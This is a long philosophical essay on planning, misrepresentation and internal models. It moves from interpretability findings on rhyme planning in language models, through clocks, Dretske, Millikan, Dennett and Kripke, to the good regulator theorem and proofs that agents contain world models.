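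These plans control conduct, and a search that connects boxes to targets is a fair example of reasoning about means. But changing the plan and watching the moves change can't show whether a plan, once formed, resists reconsideration. To test that, one would have to leave the plan alone and change the puzzle, for example by opening a slightly shorter route, and then compare the network with a copy that reached the same position with its memory wiped. If the copy took the new route and the original registered the change but kept to the old one, the original's plan would have some of the stability that Bratman describes.

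The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a line ending in "grab it" and found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. When they suppressed the feature for one rhyme at the line break and activated another, the model ended the next line differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect.

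Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that suppressing "rabbit" led to a line that ended in "habit", while activating "green" led to a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In each case the model wrote different words to lead up to the new ending. The chosen ending therefore shaped the words before it, much as Bratman's flight shaped his choice between the taxi and the bus, although the model's whole plan covered fewer than a dozen words.

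Other models may not work this way. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui intervened, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The other models didn't use it there to write the line, so their activity at the line break doesn't meet even the condition of control.

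Resistance is difficult to assess in language models. In a typical model, the activity at a given point depends only on the text up to that point, so nothing the model writes later can change what it computed at the line break, though later steps may or may not use that activity. "Rabbit" therefore remains available throughout the line, but only because the model cannot erase it, whereas an agent can reconsider an intention. A researcher could still test for something like resistance by supplying the first half of a line that suits "habit" slightly better than "rabbit", then comparing which word the model ends the line with when the activity at the line break is intact and when the "rabbit" feature is suppressed. If it wrote "rabbit" in the first case and "habit" in the second, its earlier choice would be keeping it to a rhyme that it would no longer choose afresh.

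## How a clock, a map or a machine can be wrong

Anything that has an intention can fail to carry it out, and anything that has a belief can believe something false. So saying that a system believes or says something implies that it could get that thing wrong. Suppose someone scratches a line on a wheel, spins it, and announces that wherever the line stops, the wheel is saying the correct time. Because every position counts as right, the wheel can never be wrong, and nobody can learn the time from it.

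According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, treats it as a criterion that any theory must meet. The criterion applies to a system of signs or states, and not every one of them has to be capable of being false. "Seven is prime", for example, could not be false, but it is still meaningful, and it belongs to a language in which a similar sentence, "Nine is prime", is false.

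### Four ways a clock can let someone down

When the clocks go back an hour in October, a kitchen clock that nobody has reset will show four o'clock when it is three. The reading is false, even though the mechanism runs at the right rate.

A malfunction is a fault in the mechanism. A worn gear may stick and stop a clock's hands at eight. The clock can still give a true reading, as in Bertrand Russell's example of a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to be right. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) calls an artefact's failure to do what it is supposed to do a "dysfunction", and argues that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level at which we describe it. A copy of a chess program that loses because of a bad scoring formula is working as its code specifies, so the copy isn't broken even if the design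 is poor.

When someone misuses a clock or a map, the mistake is the user's. A guest at a London hotel misses her train because she overlooks the "Tokyo" label on the lobby clock. A driver who takes the width of a line on a road map for the width of the road has misread an accurate map.

A digital clock with a flat battery gives no time, so it isn't wrong. Many digital clocks flash 12:00 after a power cut, but they aren't giving a time either, because the flashing means that the figures should be ignored. Whether a blank means anything depends on convention. On a map that marks every church, an empty field means that there is no church there. If the map doesn't mark postboxes, the empty field doesn't show whether there is one.

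### Being right and being informative

A 12-hour dial read to the minute has 12 × 60 = 720 positions, each correct twice a day, so a stopped clock is right twice a day. A clock that loses a minute a day is right again only after it has lost 720 minutes, which takes 720 days, or nearly two years. In *The Two Clocks*, Carroll teases a reader who agrees that it is better for a clock to be right more often, but then prefers the one that loses a minute a day.

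The more slowly a clock loses time, the less often it is exactly right. In a version of the joke that the website Cut the Knot takes from Howard Eves, a watch loses one second a day. It must lose twelve hours, or 43,200 seconds, before it shows the right time again, so it is right about once in 118 years.

Carroll counts the occasions on which each clock is right. If we count minutes instead, the stopped clock is right for 2 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or 1 in 720. The clock that loses a minute a day passes through the correct time so slowly that its correct minutes add up to about one day in 720. The two clocks tie, so counting minutes doesn't explain why anyone would prefer the running clock either.

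A clock gives information about the time if its readings rule out some possibilities. To someone with no idea of the time, all 720 positions of the hands are equally likely, and identifying the right one takes log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits. The information she gets from a clock is this figure minus the uncertainty that remains after she looks at it. A clock stopped at eight shows the same reading whatever the time is, so it leaves all 720 possibilities open and gives her 9.5 − 9.5 = 0 bits. Carroll advises watching the stopped clock closely, because at the very moment it is right it will be eight o'clock. That is true, but she would need another clock to know when that moment had come.

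A clock that is always five minutes slow is never right, but it still carries the full 9.5 bits of information about the time, because each reading corresponds to exactly one time. Anyone who knows about the delay can add five minutes to get the correct time.

How much information a reader gets from the clock that loses a minute a day depends on what else she knows. If she knows that someone set it correctly 30 days ago, she can add half an hour and get all 9.5 bits. If she knows only that someone set it correctly on one of the last 32 days, 32 times remain possible. Choosing among them would take another 5 bits, so she has got about 4.5 from the clock. If nobody can remember when it was last set, she may learn nothing from it.

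### Reading the dial differently

An explorer who had never seen a clock might study one that is always five minutes slow. She notices that the hands stand at what we call 3:00 whenever it is 3:05. She could conclude that this position means 3:05 and that the clock is always right. There are 720 ways to shift the reading of the dial by a whole number of minutes, and the clock is always right under one of them and always wrong under the other 719. It moves the same way in every case, so she can't tell from its movements which reading is correct.

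People read dials by different conventions. Ethiopians commonly count the hours of the day from dawn, so seven in the morning by the international convention is one o'clock. A watch in Addis Ababa that shows one at that moment is right by the Ethiopian convention and six hours slow by the international one.

Irregular errors are harder to reinterpret as correct readings. If a clock is right on nine days and five minutes slow on the tenth, no fixed correction makes it right on all ten. An interpreter could say that the dial means something different on the tenth day, but she would need a separate rule for each irregular error, and would soon be recording what the clock did rather than using it to tell the time.

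Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, draws the same contrast for minds. Mistaking a fat horse in the distance for a cow is an occasional error. A mind misrepresents reliably if it gets something wrong in the same way every time. For example, if physical objects have no colours, we are always wrong when we experience tomatoes as red. She compares this to a test that gives consistent scores but doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

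People's intentions determine how an ordinary clock should be read. The maker printed a 3 on the dial, and whoever hung the clock expected the household to read it in the usual way. Even a family that keeps its clock five minutes fast to avoid missing the bus relies on the usual reading, since the trick works only if a glance at the dial makes it seem later than it is.

But intentions can change, and what a clock represents can change with them. The Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum displays a watch that stopped at 8:15, when the atomic bomb exploded. It can no longer be used to tell the time, but as a record of when the bomb exploded, it is correct at any hour. Appealing to intentions also doesn't explain how an animal's states can be about things when nobody designed or reads them, or how intentions themselves can be about things.

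### Indicator functions and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske looked for a kind of error that wouldn't depend on anyone's intentions. His paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) considers a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit. In Grice's natural sense, the ring doesn't mean that somebody has pushed the button, since nobody has. But as Feser (2010) explains, we ordinarily take even a faulty bell's ring to mean this, because the bell's function is to indicate it. Dretske called this "functional meaning". People gave the bell its function, so he hoped to find functions that come from an organism's biological needs instead.

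His example was a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north. The magnets line the bacteria up with the field, so they swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can make them swim up into that water and die.

We could say that the bacteria's magnets misinformed them about where the safe water was, or equally that the magnets indicate only the direction of the local magnetic field and indicated it correctly. On the second description, nothing in the bacteria was wrong, although they died.

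The difficulty is general. Altschul (2015) credits Fodor with introducing it in 1984 as the disjunction problem. A disjunction is a statement formed with "or".

1. Suppose that an animal's inner state means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses cause a certain state, and so do cows on dark nights.
3. By the supposition, the state means "horse or cow on a dark night".
4. When a cow causes it on a dark night, it is therefore true.
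5. We can add any other reliable cause to the list in the same way. No such cause can ever make the state false.

Dretske thought that learning could limit the candidates for what an animal's internal state means. An animal may recognise the same danger by its smell, shape or sound, and can learn to recognise it by new signs. Since the set of signs changes as the animal learns, only the danger is a stable candidate for what the state means.

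Fodor replied that this requires a sharp line between a training period, when the state acquires its meaning, and a later period, when the animal can make mistakes, and he questioned whether anything marks the end of training. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection should be able to give innate states theirs over many generations. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not show that misrepresentation is possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory.

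Fodor's solution does not rely on functions. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, since looking like a horse would not otherwise help a cow to cause one. Horses would cause these thoughts even if cows didn't. Fodor concluded that the thought is about horses and is mistaken when a cow causes it. Dennett objects with an example from Twin Earth. If some of that planet's substitute for water reached us and caused Fodor's inner symbol for water, it would do so whether or not real water did. By Fodor's rule, the symbol would then mean "water or the substitute", and he would not be mistaken when the substitute caused it.

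### What a signal's users need

In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan explains what a signal means by looking at what uses it instead of what causes it. David Papineau illustrates the approach in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that have three alarm calls. They run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. Each call means that the listeners are in the situation where their response to it would help them survive. If a monkey gives the leopard call when it sees a large dog, the call is false.

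Millikan's theory gives a definite answer for the bacteria, which is that the magnets' alignment represents where the safe water is. The mechanism that makes a bacterium swim uses the alignment, and swimming in that direction helped its ancestors because the water there had little oxygen. This holds even though oxygen has no effect on the magnets, and a bar magnet makes the alignment false. The theory also allows a signal to be false most of the time. A beaver that slaps the water with its tail makes other beavers dive. Even if nine slaps in ten were false alarms, a slap would still mean danger, because an unnecessary dive does very little harm, while a beaver that misses a predator may be killed.

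Clocks have a history of this kind too. Makers kept copying the standard dial because people who read it in the standard way arrived on time. This history gives us a reason to call the slow clock wrong without appealing to anyone's beliefs or intentions.

In Millikan's theory, error depends entirely on the past. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a working clock, the clock would have no function and could not be slow. Davidson imagined a similar case in 1987, in which lightning in a swamp produces Swampman, a perfect duplicate of Davidson. Critics find it hard to accept the theory's implication that Swampman would at first have no beliefs, and so could not be mistaken, even though he would answer questions exactly as Davidson did.

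Selection may also leave a signal's content vague, as Fodor said of the frog. *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (Dennett, 1987) discusses experiments in which toads kept striking at dummy prey indefinitely. Jörg-Peter Ewert, who studied the toads, described one type of nerve signal as meaning "stimulus recognized as prey". A toad that strikes at a piece of card is wrong every time under that wording, but not under a looser one. Dennett thinks Ewert's choice of words was pragmatic, and defends it because it explains how the signal normally helps the toad get food.

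Mendelovici argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have trouble accounting for reliable misrepresentation. On each theory, a state gets its content in certain conditions, such as those in which it helped the organism's ancestors, and can't be false in those conditions. But consistent errors could be useful. Even if nothing is really red, someone whose car always looks red can find it in a car park by looking for red. She thinks we should not rule out by definition that our ancestors survived with the help of states that were always false.

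Marc Artiga agreed in 2013 that selection-based theories can't allow for the clearest cases of reliable misrepresentation, but denied that this was a defect. Mendelovici's *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016) defends her argument against him. We can call the slow clock wrong every time because its dial has a meaning that doesn't depend on this particular clock. An inner state that nobody reads has no dial, so to say that it is always wrong, Mendelovici needs some other source of content to take the dial's place.

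### Charity and the limits of error

An interpretationist instead chooses a reading by assuming that the system is mostly right. If a reading attributes too much error to the system, it makes more sense to change the reading. This principle is too lenient for the slow clock, because the most charitable reading is that the clock is never wrong.

An interpreter has a better case for calling a clock wrong if the clock guides something. Suppose a robot's charging station opens at 3:00 and shuts at 3:02, and the robot's internal clock is five minutes slow. If the robot arrives when its clock reads 3:00, it finds the station shut. Saying that its clock is slow explains why it doesn't get charged. If it learns to arrive when its clock reads 2:55, it gets charged, and there is no longer a failure for the supposed error to explain. A charitable interpretation must therefore consider what a system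 does with its states as well as what they correlate with.

Dennett suggests that evolution supports the principle of charity, because a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless the beliefs were mostly true. Fodor and Lepore reply that even if this were true, it would be a fact about our history, and epistemologists could use the fossil record to refute scepticism. They also doubt that true beliefs are always more advantageous. The beaver's alarm partly supports this doubt, since a signal that is usually false can keep a colony alive.

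### The coin machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett describes a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes into the slot, the machine enters a state he calls Q and accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into state Q. We are justified in saying that it has mistaken a disc for a quarter only because the people who build, own and use it intend it to detect quarters. Nothing in its workings shows that it detects quarters and sometimes fails, rather than detecting quarters or discs and always succeeding.

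Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. Those minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and composition as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine enters the same physical state as before, but a quarter-balboa is now the right coin and an American quarter is a kind of fake.

Dennett asks what the machine's state means when it accepts its first Panamanian coin. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the machine has detected one correctly. If the machine arrived by accident, he thinks the state means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use.

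Fodor had dismissed such examples as irrelevant because a machine's meaning is only derived from its makers. Dennett replies that our meaning is derived too. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots. Anyone who says that all machines borrow their meaning from their makers must say so of this robot. But on Richard Dawkins's view, people are also survival machines, which natural selection designed to preserve genes. Our meaning would then come from natural selection, which has no thoughts and left no record of what our parts are for.

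On this view, human errors can be as indefinite as the machine's. Suppose Jones wakes up on a planet whose animals look exactly like horses but belong to another species. He sees one and thinks "horse". Fodor and Searle hold that there must be a fact about whether Jones has mistaken it for a horse or recognised it as one of the local animals. Dennett says that if both descriptions fit equally well, there is no further fact for anyone, including Jones, to discover.

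Dennett relies heavily on the idea that we interpret natural selection as if it had chosen things for reasons. Fodor and Lepore compare this to a fairy tale in which Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy stops him. Forests either have the function of protecting soil or they don't, and telling the story can't change that. This is a good objection to the idea that an interpreter creates functions. But Dennett can accept that the history of selection is a matter of fact and still hold that it sometimes fits two descriptions. For example, the facts about the machine's past don't settle what its first coin in Panama meant.

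Some mistakes are certain even when we can't say exactly what a machine is for. A coin machine that accepts a worthless disc has made a mistake, whether it is for quarters or quarter-balboas. Similarly, if a clock's hands jump about at random, we can be sure it is wrong much of the time, even if we haven't decided whether its dial is five minutes out.

### Kripke on malfunction

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, introduces it with someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. He is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how he knows that by "+" he used to mean plus and not "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. His past answers fit both functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's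 *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, so we can't assume that either of them endorsed every step.

Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, and neither its outputs nor its physical state shows what that was. Suppose a calculator displays 5 for 68 + 57. If it is an adding machine, it has malfunctioned, but if it is a "quadding" machine, for which 5 is the correct output here, it is working perfectly. Opening the case may reveal a melted wire, but Kripke observes that a designer could have intended the wire to melt and made use of the result.

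One reply is that addition is the simpler hypothesis. If a broken carry circuit explains the 5 and several other wrong answers, "it adds, but this part has failed" describes the machine more briefly than any list of exceptions. Kripke thought simplicity could help us choose between hypotheses only if there was already a fact for them to be about. An interpretationist can reject that requirement, because on her view the best explanation of the calculator's behaviour makes it true that it adds. She must then accept that if two explanations are equally good, nothing determines whether the machine is broken.

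Kripke was reluctant to go so far in the case of people. He found it bizarre to suppose that he might have only indirect access to whether he means plus. Dennett thinks people resist his comparison with the coin machine because they share this conviction that we can simply tell what we mean. The conviction isn't much of an argument, since the sceptic is asking what fact the person who feels sure would be right about.

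### The shopping list

So far, a mismatch between a state and the world has meant that the state was wrong. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe showed that the mistake can also be in what happens in the world. In her example, a man walks round a town buying the things on a list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists contain the same words.

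Now suppose "butter" is on both lists but the man's basket contains margarine. The detective's list is a record, so it is wrong, and the detective should change "butter" to "margarine". The wife's list is an order. Changing it wouldn't correct the mistake, because the mistake is in what the man bought. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

A digital thermostat may store the number 20 twice, once as the room's temperature and once as the setting. If the room is actually at 17 degrees, the first 20 is an inaccurate record. The second is a target the room has yet to reach, and is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Because the numbers are identical, we have to look at how the thermostat uses them to tell which is which. A change in the room's temperature normally changes the first number, while the second normally leads the thermostat to change the room's temperature.

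The robot that went to its charger's old location could likewise have wanted to be there or been mistaken about where the charger was. An observer could find out which by letting it see the charger, but such a test isn't always possible. A robot that reaches its charging station at 3:05 may have wanted to arrive at 3:00 but had a slow clock, or it may have wanted to arrive at 3:05 and succeeded. If it can tell the time only by its internal clock, both descriptions may fit everything it could do.

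A person can fail to do what he intends without having a false belief about what he is doing. The man may have mistaken the margarine for butter, in which case a false belief explains his failure. Or he may have known which tub was which and picked up the wrong one while he was talking.

A chess program can lose its queen through either kind of mistake. If its record of the board puts an enemy knight on the wrong square, it has something like a false belief. If the record is right and its search selects a safe move, but a malfunction makes the program play a different one, it has failed to do what it chose. The program that brought its queen out early may have made neither mistake. If its board record was accurate and it played the moves it had selected, the problem was in how it scored positions. We could call those scores false if they were meant to forecast who would win, but only bad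 if they were meant as instructions for choosing a move.

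## Whether successful control requires an internal model

A chess program uses its record of the board to choose moves, so it can lose its queen because the record is wrong. A thermostat with a bimetal strip keeps a room warm without any such record. The thermostat seems to show that a system can control something without an internal model of it, meaning a part whose states correspond to states of the world and that the system uses to predict or choose. The cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They concluded that the brain must model its environment, because it regulates the organism's survival.

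### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a disturbance S, a regulator's action R, and an outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. Suppose S is the weather and R is one of three controls in a greenhouse. The table shows the temperature Z inside.

| Weather | Heater on | Vents open | Blinds down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 5°C | 10°C |
| Mild | 30°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C |

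Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. The best regulator makes it as small as possible. It doesn't matter which outcome the regulator produces. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, or about 177°C, and scores almost perfectly.

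Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. A regulator turns on the heater in cold weather and lowers the blinds in hot weather, but in mild weather it tosses a coin to choose between the heater and the vents. The greenhouse is at 20°C five times in six and at 30°C otherwise, so its temperature has an entropy of about 0.65 bits. The proof shows why such a regulator can't be the best.

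1. Suppose that a best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same weather, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. One of these outcomes is at least as probable overall as the other. The regulator could take the action that leads to it more often, and the other action less often.
3. This would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy.
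4. The regulator was therefore not the best. In any given weather, all the actions that a best regulator takes must lead to the same outcome.
5. It can pick one of those actions and always take it, without changing the outcome.
6. The simplest best regulator therefore takes exactly one action in each state of S. In other words, R is a function of S.

In the greenhouse, the regulator should stop using the heater in mild weather. It could still choose at random between the vents and the blinds, because both lead to 20°C, but Conant and Ashby would call this unnecessarily complex. They accept that best regulators of this kind need not be models in their sense.

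The conclusion is much weaker than the title. A regulator that lowers the blinds in both mild and hot weather is among the simplest of the best regulators, though its actions don't distinguish the two. If somebody installed an air conditioner that produced 20°C in all weather, a regulator could leave it on permanently. Its action would still be a function of the weather, but only trivially, because it would never change. Harwood points out that nobody would sensibly call this a model.

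Conant and Ashby considered examples of models ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to electric currents that behave like the underground water of Arizona, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They admitted that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. The definition they chose requires only that a mapping turn the system's events into the regulator's actions, so the regulator need not contain anything it could consult.

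### When a regulator must store a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. One problem is that the regulator in the proof receives the state S directly, so a regulator that merely copied S into its output would count as a model of it. Wentworth first repairs this by giving the regulator only evidence from which it could work out S, such as a barometer reading. Its best action is still a function of S, but this shows only that it behaves as if it works out S and then acts. It might go straight from the reading to the action.

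If the evidence leaves some doubt about the state, the simplest best action depends on the probability of each possible state given the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also drops the assumption that S and R completely determine the outcome.

Wentworth's more ambitious repair shows when a regulator has to store something. Suppose a controller reads its instruments at dusk but receives its task only at dawn, when it can't look at the readings again. Storage takes resources, so the controller should store as little as it can while still making the best choice at dawn. Wentworth argues that it must then store exactly the probabilities of the possible states, in some code.

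If two sets of readings lead to the same probabilities, the same choices will be best at dawn, so storing any difference between them would be wasteful. If they lead to different probabilities, some possible task must call for different choices, so the controller must store them differently. Suppose that one set of readings gives a 30% chance of frost and another gives 31%. If a frost would kill unprotected plants worth £200, and protecting them costs £61, then protecting them pays only if the chance of frost exceeds 61/200, or 30.5%. A controller that might face this task therefore has to store which of the two chances the readings gave.

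This theorem does put a model inside the regulator, in the memory that lasts from dusk to dawn. It also shows that the model is necessary because the regulator must prepare for many tasks without knowing which will come up. But the theorem applies only if the regulator chooses perfectly and stores nothing superfluous, and if the tasks are varied enough to separate any two sets of probabilities. A thermostat has only one task and can act on the temperature as soon as it senses it.

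### The steam-engine governor

James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed, is the most famous supposed example of control without representation. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When it slows too much, the arms drop and open the valve again.

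In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to challenge the idea that minds must work like computers. He contrasted it with an imaginary governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve, and starts again. That governor would need to represent the speed, for example as a number. Watt's governor has no separate steps for measuring and calculating. Its arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and van Gelder thought equations describing how they change together explained this better than talk of representations.

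An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms stands for the speed. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, l the arm's length, g the acceleration due to gravity, and ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second, then at a steady speed

cos θ = g / (lω²).

If a centrifugal governor's arms are 30 centimetres long, their angle from the vertical is about 34° at 60 turns a minute and 53° at 70. Van Gelder objected that this relation between angle and speed holds only at steady speeds, because the arms lag behind while the speed is changing. The arm angle and the engine speed also continuously affect each other, and he thought this mutual influence was too subtle for the notion of representation to capture.

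The philosopher William Bechtel defended the reply in 1998, arguing that the arms carry information about the speed and that the valve depends on it. The lag is a poor reason to disagree, because an ordinary thermometer also lags behind the temperature. The arms can even give a false reading. If rust fixed them at 34°, the valve would stay open as if the engine were turning slowly, whatever its actual speed. On Millikan's theory, which is based on what a signal's user needs, this would be a false signal.

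Even if the arms represent the speed, they aren't much of a model, because nothing in the governor can be used to work out what would happen if the valve opened further without actually opening it. The philosopher William Ramsey would deny that the arms represent anything, because he requires a representation to do more than pass on the effect of a cause.

The governor nevertheless comes close to being a model by Conant and Ashby's definition. When the load on the engine increases, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed with the valve slightly wider open. At steady speeds the valve's position is therefore a function of the load, though no part of the governor is there to indicate the load.

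Conant and Ashby considered such devices inferior because they respond only after something has gone wrong. By contrast, when icy air blows over a cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled. A single rule that links cold skin to producing heat would be enough to explain this apparent prediction, so anticipating a disturbance doesn't require a model of where the disturbance came from or what will happen next.

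### Termites and travellers

A termite colony builds an elaborate mound although no termite has a plan of it. Each insect responds to its immediate surroundings, including what other termites have just done there, and their combined work produces the mound. Dennett often compares the human mind to such a colony. On his view, no central self directs the parts, although from outside it looks as if somebody is in charge.

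The philosopher J. T. Ismael, in *Saving the Baby* (2006), accepts that much organised behaviour arises in this way, but argues that some systems instead steer by a map that includes themselves. To use the map, such a system has to locate itself on it and keep that position up to date. This combines information from different sources into one picture that guides the whole system's behaviour. Ismael thinks this gives us a self that is neither a fiction, as Dennett holds, nor a separate soul.

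An agent with a map must also work out where it is on the map. A tourist with a perfect map of London will still go the wrong way if she thinks she is at Euston when she is at King's Cross. Once she knows where she is, she can plan a route she has never taken and change it when she hears that a bridge is closed. A termite, by contrast, responds to an obstacle only when it reaches it.

Ismael's distinction concerns how a system is organised, not what it is made of. A single nerve cell doesn't know the streets of London, just as a single termite doesn't know the shape of its mound, but billions of nerve cells may together form a map of the streets and keep track of a position on it. So a system made of simple parts may still have a map, though its success doesn't show that it has one, since termites build very good mounds without one. To find out, we need to know whether something inside the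 system serves as a map and something else marks the system's place on it. If belief is a map by which we steer, as Frank Ramsey said, marking the system's place matters as much as having the map.

### Reading a system's states as beliefs

An interpretationist can ask whether a system's states can be read consistently as beliefs, without asking whether any of them is a map of the outside world. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) turn this question into a mathematical test in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They consider a machine whose state changes when it receives an input. An interpretation assigns each state probabilities for hypotheses about the outside world, and includes a model of how likely each input is under each hypothesis.

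The interpretation is consistent if the probabilities always change as Bayes' rule requires. In the simplest case, where the hidden facts don't change, suppose that input s takes the machine from state y to state y′. Then for every hypothesis h,

ψ(h | y′) = φ(s | h) ψ(h | y) / Σₖ φ(s | k) ψ(k | y).

Here ψ(h | y) is the probability that the interpretation assigns to hypothesis h in state y, and φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if h is true. The sum in the denominator covers all the hypotheses. The condition must hold for every state and for every input that the attributed beliefs allow.

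One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one whenever a coin lands heads and down by one whenever it lands tails. We can read it as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing. Suppose the first coin lands heads three times in four and the second one time in four. On this reading, a count of 0 means each coin has a probability of 50%, a count of 1 means the first coin has a probability of 75%, and a count of 2 means it has a probability of 90%. If the next toss is tails, the counter goes from 2 back to 1, and Bayes' rule also lowers the first coin's probability from 90% to 75%.

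The same counter has other consistent readings. If one coin lands heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, then a count of 1 means 90% and a count of 2 means almost 99%. We can't tell which reading is right from how the counter moves. Virgo and colleagues accept this, though they leave open that a designer's intentions or natural selection might settle it. The beliefs can also be consistent but false, since the coin might be fair, or the device might be counting people in and out of a shop.

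Not every interpretation fits every machine. If a machine has a finite number of states and could move by chance from any state to any other, whatever the input, its only consistent interpretations are trivial. A nontrivial interpretation has to match how the machine works, but it doesn't require any state to have parts that correspond to parts of the world.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, extended this approach to control. They work with possibilities instead of probabilities, and they count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that it never leaves once it has entered. Each situation combines a state of the agent with a state of its surroundings. They prove that every such regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates consistently and acts on successfully.

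McCarthy's thermostat, set to 20 degrees, shows how the proof works. Suppose the room can be at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heating is on and cools by one degree if the heating is off. The thermostat then senses the temperature and switches the heating on at 19 or off at 21.

Starting at 19 degrees with the heating on, the room warms to 20 and then 21. The heating then turns off, the room cools through 20 to 19, and the cycle repeats. So the heating is on only when the room is at 19 or 20, and off only when it is at 20 or 21. In the proof, we therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 when the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 when the heating is off.

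These beliefs update consistently. If the heating is on and the thermostat then senses 21 degrees, it switches to the state in which it "believes" the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is true but less precise than the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues permit such losses of information, which they call forgetting.

They conclude, against Conant and Ashby, that a designer need not begin by building a model. Their theorem covers every good regulator by allowing the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that everything is as it should be. This interpretation is consistent but uninformative. At the other extreme, a detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that change with what she finds.

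To find these interpretations, an observer needs to know how a system's internal state changes, not just how it behaves outwardly. But the observer also chooses where the system ends, what counts as success, and which set of safe situations to use. A representationalist would say that the model belongs to the observer. Virgo and colleagues partly agree, though like Dennett they think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

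### A model recovered from behaviour

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine could behave intelligently without building a model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that a sufficiently general agent must have a model, by which they mean estimates of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state.

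They consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts, in a world with a finite number of states that it can fully observe. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, an observer who knows what the agent would do for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

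√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a lever works 30% of the time. If an agent pursues sequences of 100 sub-goals as well as possible, the error in the model it reveals is at most 0.065. If it succeeds half as often as it could, the limit is 0.092 for 100 sub-goals and 0.009 for 10,000. An agent that often fails at very long tasks can therefore still reveal an accurate model.

The observer extracts the model by asking the agent to choose between two bets: that it will succeed at most r times in 100 pulls of the lever, or that it will succeed more than r times. If r is 10, the best agent tries for more than 10 successes, and if r is 50, it tries for 50 or fewer. As r rises, its choice switches at about 30, so the observer can infer that the lever works about 30% of the time.

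Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions by doing as badly as possible on some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

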